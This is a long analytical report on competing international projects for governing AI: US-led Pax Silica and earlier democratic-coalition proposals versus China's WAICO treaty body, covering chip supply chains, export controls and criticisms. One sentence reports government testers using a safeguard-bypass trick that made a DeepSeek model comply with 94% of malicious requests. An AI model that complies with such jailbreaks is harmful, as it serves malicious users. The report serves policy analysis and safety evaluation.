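# Coalitions of democracies and China's rival organisation in the governance of AI

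## Two projects for governing AI among states

Governments use treaties, declarations, trade rules and standing organisations to shape how other countries build and use artificial intelligence. Most of this effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By late 2026 two groups of states were competing to organise this effort. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains with a growing list of signatories. China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body based in Shanghai.

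The American idea is the older of the two. In October 2020 Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that twelve "techno-democracies", democracies with large economies and strong technology sectors, should act together as a "T-12". According to CNAS (2020), the Washington think tank that Fontaine heads, the article arose from a worry that governments from Cuba to North Korea were copying China's illiberal uses of technology, and that the United States, though ahead in AI and semiconductors, had fallen behind Beijing in working out an overall strategy. Jain and Kroenig (2022) took up the theme in *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance*, written for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. The State Department launched the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 with seven signatories. By August 2026 it had 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*,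 a timeline from ITIF, a technology-policy institute. The European Union had joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

China's proposals began in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. In China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development*, a foreign ministry spokesperson presented it as a blueprint for international discussion and rule-making. GAIGI is a statement of principles and created no institution. Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for one in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* treats the announcement as a bid to offset Western rule-making. A year later, representatives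 of 29 countries signed the treaty to establish the organisation in the same city, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

### Why states want to act together

One reason is that a company in one country can train a model that people use, or misuse, everywhere, while any single state's laws mostly stop at its border. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the governance of AI a "common task" for all countries and asked for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that only global regulation will suffice because private companies do most of the development, and that the United Nations ought to have supplied it. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global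 Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, but Magliveras sees no route from these efforts to binding law.

The other reasons concern rivals. A government that restrains its own developers may see a competitor's pull ahead, and one that buys its chips abroad may have its supply cut off. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* accordingly write of reducing "excessive dependencies" and finding reliable partners. Governments also want influence, because the states that write the first rules tend to write them to suit their own industries. Much of the quarrel over membership arises because the same governments have reason to include every state, given spillover, and reason to choose their partners, given dependence and rivalry.

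### Compute and the chip supply chain

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make a frontier model. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Governments can control it more easily than the other two because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the British research institute GovAI, lists three properties that make compute easier to control. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of top-end chips, which is hard to do unnoticed. Sellers can supply one customer and refuse another. Officials can also count chips and measure what they do. A government can therefore track who holds compute, subsidise it for some projects, ration it for others, or require limits built into the hardware.

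States ration each other's access to AI mainly through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chip-making machines or related services abroad. These controls are less effective once a developer publishes a trained model, because anyone can copy the file and run it on far fewer chips than the training took. Sharing AI on open-source terms, as the Chinese government asks countries to do in GAIGI, could therefore reduce what chip controls can achieve.

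The supply chain for these chips depends on a few companies. According to the explainer *What makes compute usage regulation promising for AI governance?*, the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The lithography machines TSMC uses to make them, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, come only from the Dutch company ASML. A few cloud providers then buy many of the finished chips. Production of other inputs is also concentrated, with South Korean firms making most of the fast memory that AI chips need and China refining most of the world's rare earths.

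This geography helps explain why chip policy becomes coalition policy. Washington can forbid Nvidia to sell to China on its own authority, but it has to persuade or pressure the Dutch government to keep ASML's machines out. Yet ITIF's list of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica includes neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, does count the Netherlands among the group's founders and lists Taiwan as a guest. Chips are physical goods, so sellers will always be able to withhold them, but the industry may not stay concentrated in a handful of firms, because a state that loses access to chips has a strong reason to make its own.

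### Universal bodies, clubs and blocs

A universal body, such as the United Nations, is open to every state on the same terms. A club limits its membership and reserves some benefits for members, as the European Union does with its single market. A bloc is a group of states that acts together against another group, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did during the Cold War, and states rarely belong to both groups. A club need not have an enemy, but it can acquire one if it reserves a benefit that outsiders badly need.

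Writers on technology often treat clubs and blocs as the same thing. *The Fall and Rise of Techno Globalism* (2021), an essay by Graham Webster and Justin Sherman, warns of both "competing national or ideological blocs" and "clubs of techno-democracies or techno-autocracies" without separating the two. The distinction matters because a finding that Pax Silica reserves benefits for its members would not by itself show that it works against anyone.

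Neither project fits its category neatly. Magliveras, who analysed the WAICO treaty article by article, found that membership is open to all states, with no criteria, although the organisation's Council must approve each application. This makes the organisation close to universal on paper, but China devised it, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members, compared with the UN's 193 members. The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature gave the first on 6 November 2026, in a session that Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) covers.

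Pax Silica looks more like a club. Its signatories say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and speak of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They do not name China. In an analysis of what India could gain from joining, Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers already call it a club and expect insiders to be able to enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain.

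Clubs also differ in how they choose members. Some judge states by their values, and others by their capability, meaning what they have or can make. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation with a mandate to safeguard human rights (Daily Sabah, *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*), expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. OPEC admits countries that export a lot of crude oil, whatever their form of government. The T-12 proposal used both criteria, requiring members to be democracies with strong technology. Pax Silica leans towards capability. Ten of its participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration on guarding sensitive technology in November 2026. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, among the signatories, alongside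 Japan, India and Britain.

The choice of test determines which states are left out, and this was an objection to the T-12 from the start. In *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, written just after the 2020 American election, Feldstein thought that one small group would struggle both to deny China key technologies and to promote democratic norms, because the two jobs call for different partners and tools. He also noted that a group of ten or twelve rich democracies would exclude digital "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil. All three signed the WAICO treaty in July 2026, though this doesn't prove that exclusion drove them to it, since no T-12 ever formed and WAICO is easy to join.

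### The main dates

The leaders of the two projects also deal with each other directly. Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) led with the new line of communication, while Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, stressed that the meeting produced no binding agreement. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before that meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

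The table shows these meetings alongside the growth of the two groups. The Elcano Royal Institute dates the signing of Pax Silica to 11 December 2025, but Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the notice for an event with the American official who signed, gives 12 December.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Cohen and Fontaine propose the T-12 | CNAS |
| June 2022 | The Atlantic Council publishes a report on a democratic technology alliance | Jain and Kroenig |
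| 18 October 2023 | Xi announces GAIGI in Beijing | China Daily |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang announces the plan for WAICO in Shanghai | Outlook Business |
| 12 December 2025 | Seven states sign the Pax Silica Declaration | Hudson Institute |
| June 2026 | The European Union joins Pax Silica | European Commission |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO treaty | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
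| 25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington to continue an AI dialogue | Mills |
| 6 November 2026 | China ratifies the WAICO treaty | Xinhua |
| November 2026 | Ten Pax Silica participants sign the San Francisco Declaration | Combs |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance |

### Three disputed questions

Chinese officials and state media argue that clubs deepen rivalry. GAIGI contains a line against "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and in Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli called the November signatories an "exclusive small circle" whose policy would raise costs and slow innovation for everyone, including the signatories' own companies. Webster and Sherman made a related complaint from the American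 side years earlier. But the United States was restricting chip sales to China well before Pax Silica existed, so critics have to show that the club, itself a product of the rivalry, makes matters worse than they would have been without it.

Both projects can be suspected of being hegemony in disguise, meaning leadership by one state that writes rules for others and is not equally bound by them. People usually level this charge at Washington, and the name Pax Silica adds to the suspicion because it echoes Pax Romana and Pax Americana. WAICO is open to the same charge because one state designed and hosts it, although it is a multilateral body. The relevant evidence is who drafts the texts, how members vote, who pays, and whether the leading state accepts any limit that it asks of the rest. A non-binding declaration and a treaty will differ on several of these points, and the treaty will not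 always compare favourably.

Whether the two projects help with safety is disputed. Supporters of a coalition of democracies argue that a secure lead over China would give its members room for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Sceptics reply that a slowdown among friends achieves little while the strongest rival stays outside and keeps going. The autumn meetings complicate both positions, because Trump and Xi reached their understandings bilaterally in the same weeks that both groups were adding signatures and ratifications. The hardest part of this dispute to settle from the public record is whether pressure from a rival coalition helped bring the two leaders into talks or only limited what they could agree.

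## The case for a coalition of democracies

Since 2020, American proposals for a coalition of democracies have called for members to share technology with one another, keep some of it from China, and agree on rules for its use. They differ over how much to withhold, which countries to invite, and what members would owe one another. The earliest covered all advanced technology and required little more than regular meetings. By June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, was proposing a coalition specifically for AI, with joint chip controls, joint defence, and conditions on how members govern at home.

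### From the T-12 to a technology alliance

According to CNAS's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021), the T-12 would consist of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Cohen and Fontaine wanted an informal group like the G7, without a secretariat or a promise of mutual defence. Members would begin by exchanging information, for example on the security of chip supply chains and the risks of Chinese 5G equipment. They would also set standards for new technologies, with facial recognition as a test case, and coordinate their investments and policies. Joint export controls on chip-making equipment were a later ambition.

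Cohen and Fontaine hoped the T-12 would grow to about 20 members within five years. Their candidates included Brazil and Kenya, two of the swing states that Feldstein thought the group would leave out. They expected China and Russia to see the group as a threat, but judged that democracies would lose more by failing to cooperate. On AI safety, they thought members could share what they learned and could even try, carefully, to work with illiberal states.

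CNAS's *Common Code* (2020) came out eight days after the T-12 article and describes in more detail how such a group would run. Core members would need a large economy, broad capability in critical technologies, and a commitment to liberal democracy, the rule of law and human rights. CNAS proposed Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, plus the European Union without a vote. This list adds Italy and the Netherlands to the T-12 and leaves out Finland, India, Israel and Sweden, though CNAS called India a logical candidate to join later.

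Including the Netherlands fits the group's purpose because CNAS put controls on chip-making equipment among its first priorities, and ASML, which makes that equipment, is Dutch. Cohen and Fontaine had left those controls for later. CNAS also wanted common norms for surveillance technology and a consortium to build chip factories, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion each. Each country would have one vote, and the group would act by consensus. This would keep the United States from overruling small members, but it would also let any member block a control that hurt its own companies.

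Jain and Kroenig called their version the Democratic Technology Alliance and gave it a smaller core of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea and the European Union. The Netherlands, India, Israel, Finland and Sweden would join on particular issues, as could some non-democracies. Much of the plan concerns China. Members would screen Chinese investments by common standards, harmonise their export controls, restrict their own investors' stakes in Chinese technology firms, prosecute theft of trade secrets, and perhaps use tariffs to offset Chinese subsidies.

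Democracies would do all this jointly because investors and companies can get around restrictions that only one country imposes. If Israel refuses a Chinese investment in an AI company that the United States would allow, the investor can go to the United States instead. And if the United States alone bans investment in Chinese technology, American investors lose business while Chinese firms raise the money elsewhere.

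Jain and Kroenig also proposed that democracies agree on norms among themselves before taking them to China and Russia. They thought Washington and Beijing might be too far apart to begin with a deal between the two, as some people favour, and that the United States would bargain better with its allies already behind it. They answered the objection that an alliance would polarise the world by saying that the world was already polarised. This is a reasonable description of 2022, but an alliance could still add to the polarisation.

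### AI moves to the centre

Amodei narrowed the idea to AI in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about medicine, poverty and economic growth, includes a proposal for an "entente", or understanding, among democracies. He wanted them to have "the upper hand on the world stage" when powerful AI arrived. They would use AI to gain military superiority (what he called the stick) and offer a growing circle of countries a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, reproduces the main sentences of the proposal and argues with them one by one.

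Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. The entente was more ambitious than the T-12, which Cohen and Fontaine proposed to stop democracies from working at cross purposes. Amodei wanted democracies to win, and hoped they could turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage.

Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a quite different design, based on what hostile governments or terrorists could do with the most advanced models. A small defence group would build on the British and American AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. Its staff would do dangerous work, including training models specifically to be capable of harm, so that governments could recognise such systems and prepare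 countermeasures.

A country would need more than democratic credentials to join this group, which the four authors describe as a coalition of the "ready, willing, and able". Even Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Britain and the United States in the Five Eyes alliance, would have no automatic place. A wider group around this core would supply compute, and China would be welcome in it if it set up its own safety institute. Scientific exchange would include still more countries. Membership is limited because some of the work is secret, so China could take part in the work that isn't.

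Zelikow and colleagues also discuss an AI version of Atoms for Peace, in which leading countries share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept safeguards on their own AI activities. Export controls on hardware might enforce the bargain. They take no position on the proposal. They point out that companies rather than governments control the technology, and that the leading governments had not yet worked out their own principles, so it was too early to divide the world formally into haves and have-nots.

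Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) addresses how large a lead democracies need and describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, so China cannot match a model released that year until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States does little and Chinese models trail by only a few months, while Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the poorer countries, offering cheap, second-tier models, and China gains influence over the governments that rely on them.

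Anthropic asks for three policies to reach the better future. Governments should close the gaps in export controls, including smuggling and Chinese labs' use of data centres abroad. They should also deter distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and promote exports of American AI. The two futures differ mainly in what American policymakers do, and there is no third in which Washington tightens every restriction and China catches up anyway. Anthropic gives reasons for thinking that unlikely, chiefly China's trouble making advanced chips and memory, but it doesn't describe what a coalition should do if the controls fail.

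### The June 2026 design

A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in far more detail. He argues that AI resets geopolitics as nuclear weapons did, perhaps more so, and he rejects the habit of treating it as a tool of trade policy for spreading American technology around the world. Anthropic had just asked Washington to promote such exports. His proposed coalition has six elements.

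The supply chain comes first. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and jointly deny both to adversaries. Amodei credits American export controls with much of the country's lead in AI and wants to expand and tighten them. He calls two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step, and asks allied democracies to consider similar laws.

Members would also coordinate on risk. Amodei wants a domestic law requiring outside testing of every model above a certain compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. If other members adopted compatible rules, companies could comply more easily and regulators could learn from one another. Police and intelligence agencies would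 also work together against threats such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon.

Members would also use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic gains faster within the coalition, and would coordinate to bring them to developing countries. Amodei's example is medicine, where a shared approval system could get AI-designed drugs tested and approved sooner. He also proposes macroeconomic cooperation, because he expects AI to put many people out of work, and a jobs crisis in one country can spread to its neighbours. Governments would coordinate the support they give people, which in his domestic plan ranges from wage insurance to a basic income.

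The biggest change from 2020 is mutual defence, which Cohen and Fontaine had ruled out. The coalition would make sure that its members produced enough AI-run cyberdefences, drones and classified compute, and members would share intelligence gathered with AI. Finally, every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei had warned of this tyranny in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and he wants members to adopt safeguards against it in their own law.

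The plan for growth ties the six together. Amodei wants to keep making membership more valuable while making the disadvantages of staying out clear. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, which need little persuading, and then admit less aligned countries that are willing to meet its standards to get the benefits. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it doesn't, Amodei thinks democracies would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay repressive.

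Amodei is unclear about whether countries aligned with neither side would lose access to chips. He writes in one place of denying chips to "adversaries" and in another of denying the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition. Indonesia could stay out and keep buying Nvidia chips under the narrower wording, but would lose access to them under the broader one, although it has done nothing hostile. The plan to make staying out ever less attractive suggests the broader reading, which would make the coalition less like a club and more like a bloc.

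Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon proposed the idea to Trump and other leaders at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada was in favour, but the lunch produced nothing binding. *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, from ICT Business, reports that Amodei asked for structured access to frontier models, a trade framework for chips and components that excludes China, and joint responses to AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence. That account doesn't mention the jobs crisis or the safeguards against repression.

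The table compares the main designs. The entente of 2024 was an early sketch of the June 2026 coalition, so it has no row of its own.

| Design | Members | Entry test | Shared among members | Denied to outsiders | Safety duties | Path to wider membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-12, October 2020 | Twelve democracies | Top technology sector, advanced economy, liberal democracy | Information, standards, investment plans | Chip-making equipment, at a later stage | None; AI safety is a topic for discussion | About 20 members within five years |
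| CNAS, October 2020 | Ten democracies, plus the EU without a vote | Large economy, broad technical capability, liberal values and human rights | Chip factories, infrastructure funding, counterintelligence practice | Chip-making equipment, for China | Common norms on surveillance technology | Modest growth once the group has proved itself, with India a likely candidate |
| Jain and Kroenig, June 2022 | G7, Australia, South Korea, EU | Consolidated democracy with advanced technology | Research, data, approaches to regulation | Sensitive exports and investment, for China | Common norms for AI | Other countries join by issue; talks on norms with China and Russia |
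| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | United States and Britain, then others case by case | Ready, willing and able to do secret defence work | Threat evaluations, countermeasures | The most sensitive research | Members evaluate the gravest threats and prepare defences | Suppliers' group open to China; wider scientific exchange |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Like-minded democracies first | The coalition's standards, including safeguards against repression at home | Chips, equipment, economic benefits, defence, intelligence | Chips and chip-making equipment | Compatible testing rules for four kinds of risk | Rising benefits for members and rising costs for others, until ideally all join |

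### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to frontier models, and much of what it asks of governments would help its business. Tighter chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its models from low-cost imitation, and export promotion would enlarge its market. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* pointed out that the June essay came out in the same week as a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, and that the company had filed a draft for a stock-market listing early that month. More generally, the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* complains that debates on AI policy too often confuse national security with the protection of incumbents.

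Some of Anthropic's positions cost it money. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, said that since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in restricted regions such as China, and that no other frontier developer had gone so far. Anthropic's proposed testing rules would also bind Anthropic. The Decoder reports that they would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

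This interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's figures, but not to think the argument wrong. Other people had made most of it in the T-12 article and *Common Code* before the company existed. The versions aren't wholly independent, however. Amodei thanks Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny for comments on his drafts, and Cuéllar and Matheny wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* with two others.

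### The argument in five premises

The case that Amodei and Anthropic make comes down to five premises.

1. AI will decide which nations hold military and economic power.
2. An autocracy backed by AI could be permanent.
3. Democracies hold the scarce inputs to frontier AI.
4. A lead over autocracies buys time for safety.
5. The benefits of membership will draw other countries in.

From these they conclude that democracies should form a coalition that shares the inputs among its members and denies them to adversaries.

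All five are empirical claims that events could prove wrong. The one about autocracy also includes a value judgement, that leadership by democracies is worth securing even if this makes the contest with China harder. Anthropic makes this judgement openly when it writes that responsibility for the most advanced AI should rest with elected governments. The conclusion depends on it, because without it Chinese officials could also argue that AI decides national power and use that to justify a coalition of their own.

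The conclusion also needs the premises about power and inputs. If AI were just another industry, a coalition would amount to a trade policy, and if democracies held no scarce inputs, they would have nothing to withhold. The conclusion could hold without the other two premises, that a coalition would gain time for safety and attract other countries. A coalition that did neither might still be worth having for defence, but it would be a military alliance with a fixed membership, which is much less than Amodei promises.

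To show how much power AI could give a country, Amodei imagines a data centre running the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on. A country three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The example illustrates the premise but gives no independent reason to believe it. Jain and Kroenig instead cite history. They argue that the first three industrial revolutions, which began in the West, helped democracies lead the world for centuries. But that advantage built up over generations, while Amodei's argument depends on one that appears within a few years.

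Better evidence comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have been the first to use it against American infrastructure. A lead of months can therefore already matter in cyber conflict, though an advantage there is some way from deciding the whole balance of power. The defence group that Zelikow and colleagues propose makes sense even if AI only makes attackers more dangerous, and they take no position on how soon AI will match human abilities.

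Rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that AI may remove this limit, which could make autocracy permanent. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Xinjiang shows that AI can greatly extend surveillance, but there is no evidence yet on whether it can make a regime permanent.

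It is also unclear how a coalition would help people who already live under such a regime. North objects that better AI in the West wouldn't stop dictators from using cruder AI to great effect, at home and abroad. I think few would dispute this for a government that only wants to censor and track its own citizens. The premise is therefore a better argument for stopping Beijing from dominating other countries than for hoping to loosen its hold on China. Amodei seems to have moved in this direction. In 2024 he wanted democracies to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries and to open information channels that their rulers couldn't block, while in 2026 he writes of containment.

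**Scarce inputs.** The United States appears to have a large lead over China in computing power and private investment in AI. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate gives the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthens its controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that private investment in AI approached $286 billion in the United States in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the investment that the state directs.

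Yet in the same paper Anthropic puts American models only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. America's lead in hardware is much larger, and Anthropic blames evasion for the difference. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also train models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese labs also distil American models on a large scale.

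Better enforcement should widen the gap if Chinese labs have kept up mainly through evasion, but will widen it less if they owe more to their own talent and methods. Anthropic argues that finding better methods also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run many experiments, so a shortage of chips should hurt that work too. This is plausible, but the company gives no calculation for the lead of 12 to 24 months that it hopes to secure. The premise that democracies hold the inputs is also imprecise, since private companies own most of them, and it leaves out the rare earths that China refines.

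**Time for safety.** Anthropic expects that a close race would lead companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It also says Chinese labs are less careful. In 2025 only three of China's 13 top labs had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

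These numbers are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would slow down with a larger lead, because those companies also compete with one another. In Anthropic's preferred future, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody is giving up any of it to be more cautious. A lead gives companies time for caution only if something makes them use it that way, such as the mandatory testing Amodei wants or the pacing he called for in September 2026. Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the entente strategy harms American security.

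Anthropic also expects a large lead to make talks with China more productive, but the nuclear precedent only partly supports this. Zelikow and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first agreement, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. In their account, past arms control worked when each side understood the other's security needs and both thought they could verify a deal. A lead in AI does not create either condition.

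America's allies should be the easiest countries to attract, but in the summer of 2026 they were uneasy. At the same G7 summit where Amodei made his pitch, European governments were seeking checks on American dominance in AI, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Two weeks later the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports, though it did have a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. By then the US government was licensing frontier models case by case, and OpenAI had been forced to release GPT 5.6 in stages because of the government's concerns. A coalition can hardly attract members by sharing technology if its closest allies don't know from month to month what they will get.

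Each good model that governments can download from China also makes it easier for them to stay out of an American coalition. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) observes that Chinese models can spread without beating American ones, so long as they are useful and easy to obtain. Experts told Axios that Washington had paid too little attention to China's promotion of open-source models abroad.

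The growth of Pax Silica is evidence for the other side, although signing a non-binding declaration commits a country to little. North calls Atoms for Peace a damp squib, while Zelikow and colleagues see notable successes and failures. In any case, the comparison may make the AI version look better than it is, because Eisenhower asked countries to give up military uses of the atom, while Amodei's coalition would ask its members to build AI weapons together.

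### Democracies that misuse AI

This argument assumes that the leading democracies would use AI better than the autocracies they hold back. A writer in Current Affairs finds that assumption absurd. The writer says Amodei is handing a terrible power to "the world's most lethal military machine", under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another, and calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simple. The assumption is a problem even for readers who don't share this view of Donald Trump, because an elected government with automated surveillance and an army of drones would have the means to rule without elections.

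Amodei accepts more of this than his critic suggests. He warns that AI could allow a sudden seizure of power in a democracy, because drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to governments or to companies. He would make domestic safeguards a condition of membership. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislatures and senior commanders, perhaps through an off switch held by a judge or a legal panel. Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people or buy citizens' data in bulk from private brokers for surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the state's own.

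This is a serious reply, and it is more specific than anything in earlier designs. But the United States would fail the test today because, by Amodei's own account, its agencies can lawfully buy and analyse the data he wants to put out of their reach. He also names no body to judge whether members meet the conditions, and no procedure for suspending those that break them.

A small country that wanted chips would probably comply with the condition anyway. But the United States designs most of the chips, so its partners could not expel it without wrecking the coalition. The condition would therefore be weakest against the member with the most power to abuse. Amodei's reply would be much stronger if Congress passed the safeguards first, because American courts could then enforce them without help from allies.

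## Pax Silica, the coalition that Washington built

Pax Silica requires much less of its members than Amodei would. Governments join by signing a short declaration about supply chains that imposes no legal duties, and they need not be democracies. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs. At CSIS, a Washington think tank, he described it as an "economic security coalition" of the world's most technologically advanced economies.

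The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) traces the initiative to two older lines of American policy. The first was to protect technology. Washington tightened export controls from 2018 on, and in January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for licences to buy AI compute. The second was to promote American technology abroad through separate partnerships for networks, minerals and chips. A country could therefore be a favoured partner in one field and a second-rank one in another. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were in the second tier for compute, and objected to being expected to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration dropped the tiers. Pax Silica covers minerals, energy, factories, data centres and networks together, and all three countries have signed it.

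### What the signatories promise

The declaration uses soft verbs such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". Signatories come closest to a commitment when they "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology and "intend" to strengthen economic and national security cooperation, with "complementary actions as appropriate". They also want to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and to build trusted data centres and cables. The text contains no deadlines, budget, voting rules or penalties for inaction.

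The Pax Silica declaration contains no duty on model safety or human rights, and the words "safety", "democracy" and "human rights" do not appear in it. Signatories list frontier models as one layer of the supply chain, along with minerals and energy. They agree that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity, but don't define "trustworthy" or promise any testing.

NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version of the text as the complete declaration. It includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. The version that Japan's foreign ministry published with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lacks that paragraph and words several other phrases more mildly.

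| Subject | Version in NE Global | Version from Japan's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive" | "excessive" |
| Unfair competition | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Protecting sensitive technology | "coordinating the enforcement" of members' policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of members' policies |
| Whose access to prevent | "countries or entities of concern" | Nobody in particular |
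| Networks and data centres | "only trusted" ones, free from the control of such countries | "trusted" ones |

NE Global may have had an earlier draft, in which case negotiators removed the sharper phrases before the signing. The last row matters most, because a promise to build only trusted networks would have required governments to exclude some suppliers, presumably Chinese ones. A government that merely seeks to build trusted networks can still buy from anyone.

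Asia Times finds that the Pax Silica declaration contains nothing new on Taiwan and no concrete proposals on rare earths, but sees some value in the promise of access for countries that American protectionism has made uneasy.

### From seven signatories to 25

The seven founding members were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). India's absence at the start had caused a shock there. Elcano attributed the absence to India not yet having frontier capabilities at any critical stage of the chip industry, but India signed in New Delhi in February, within three months of the launch. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring.

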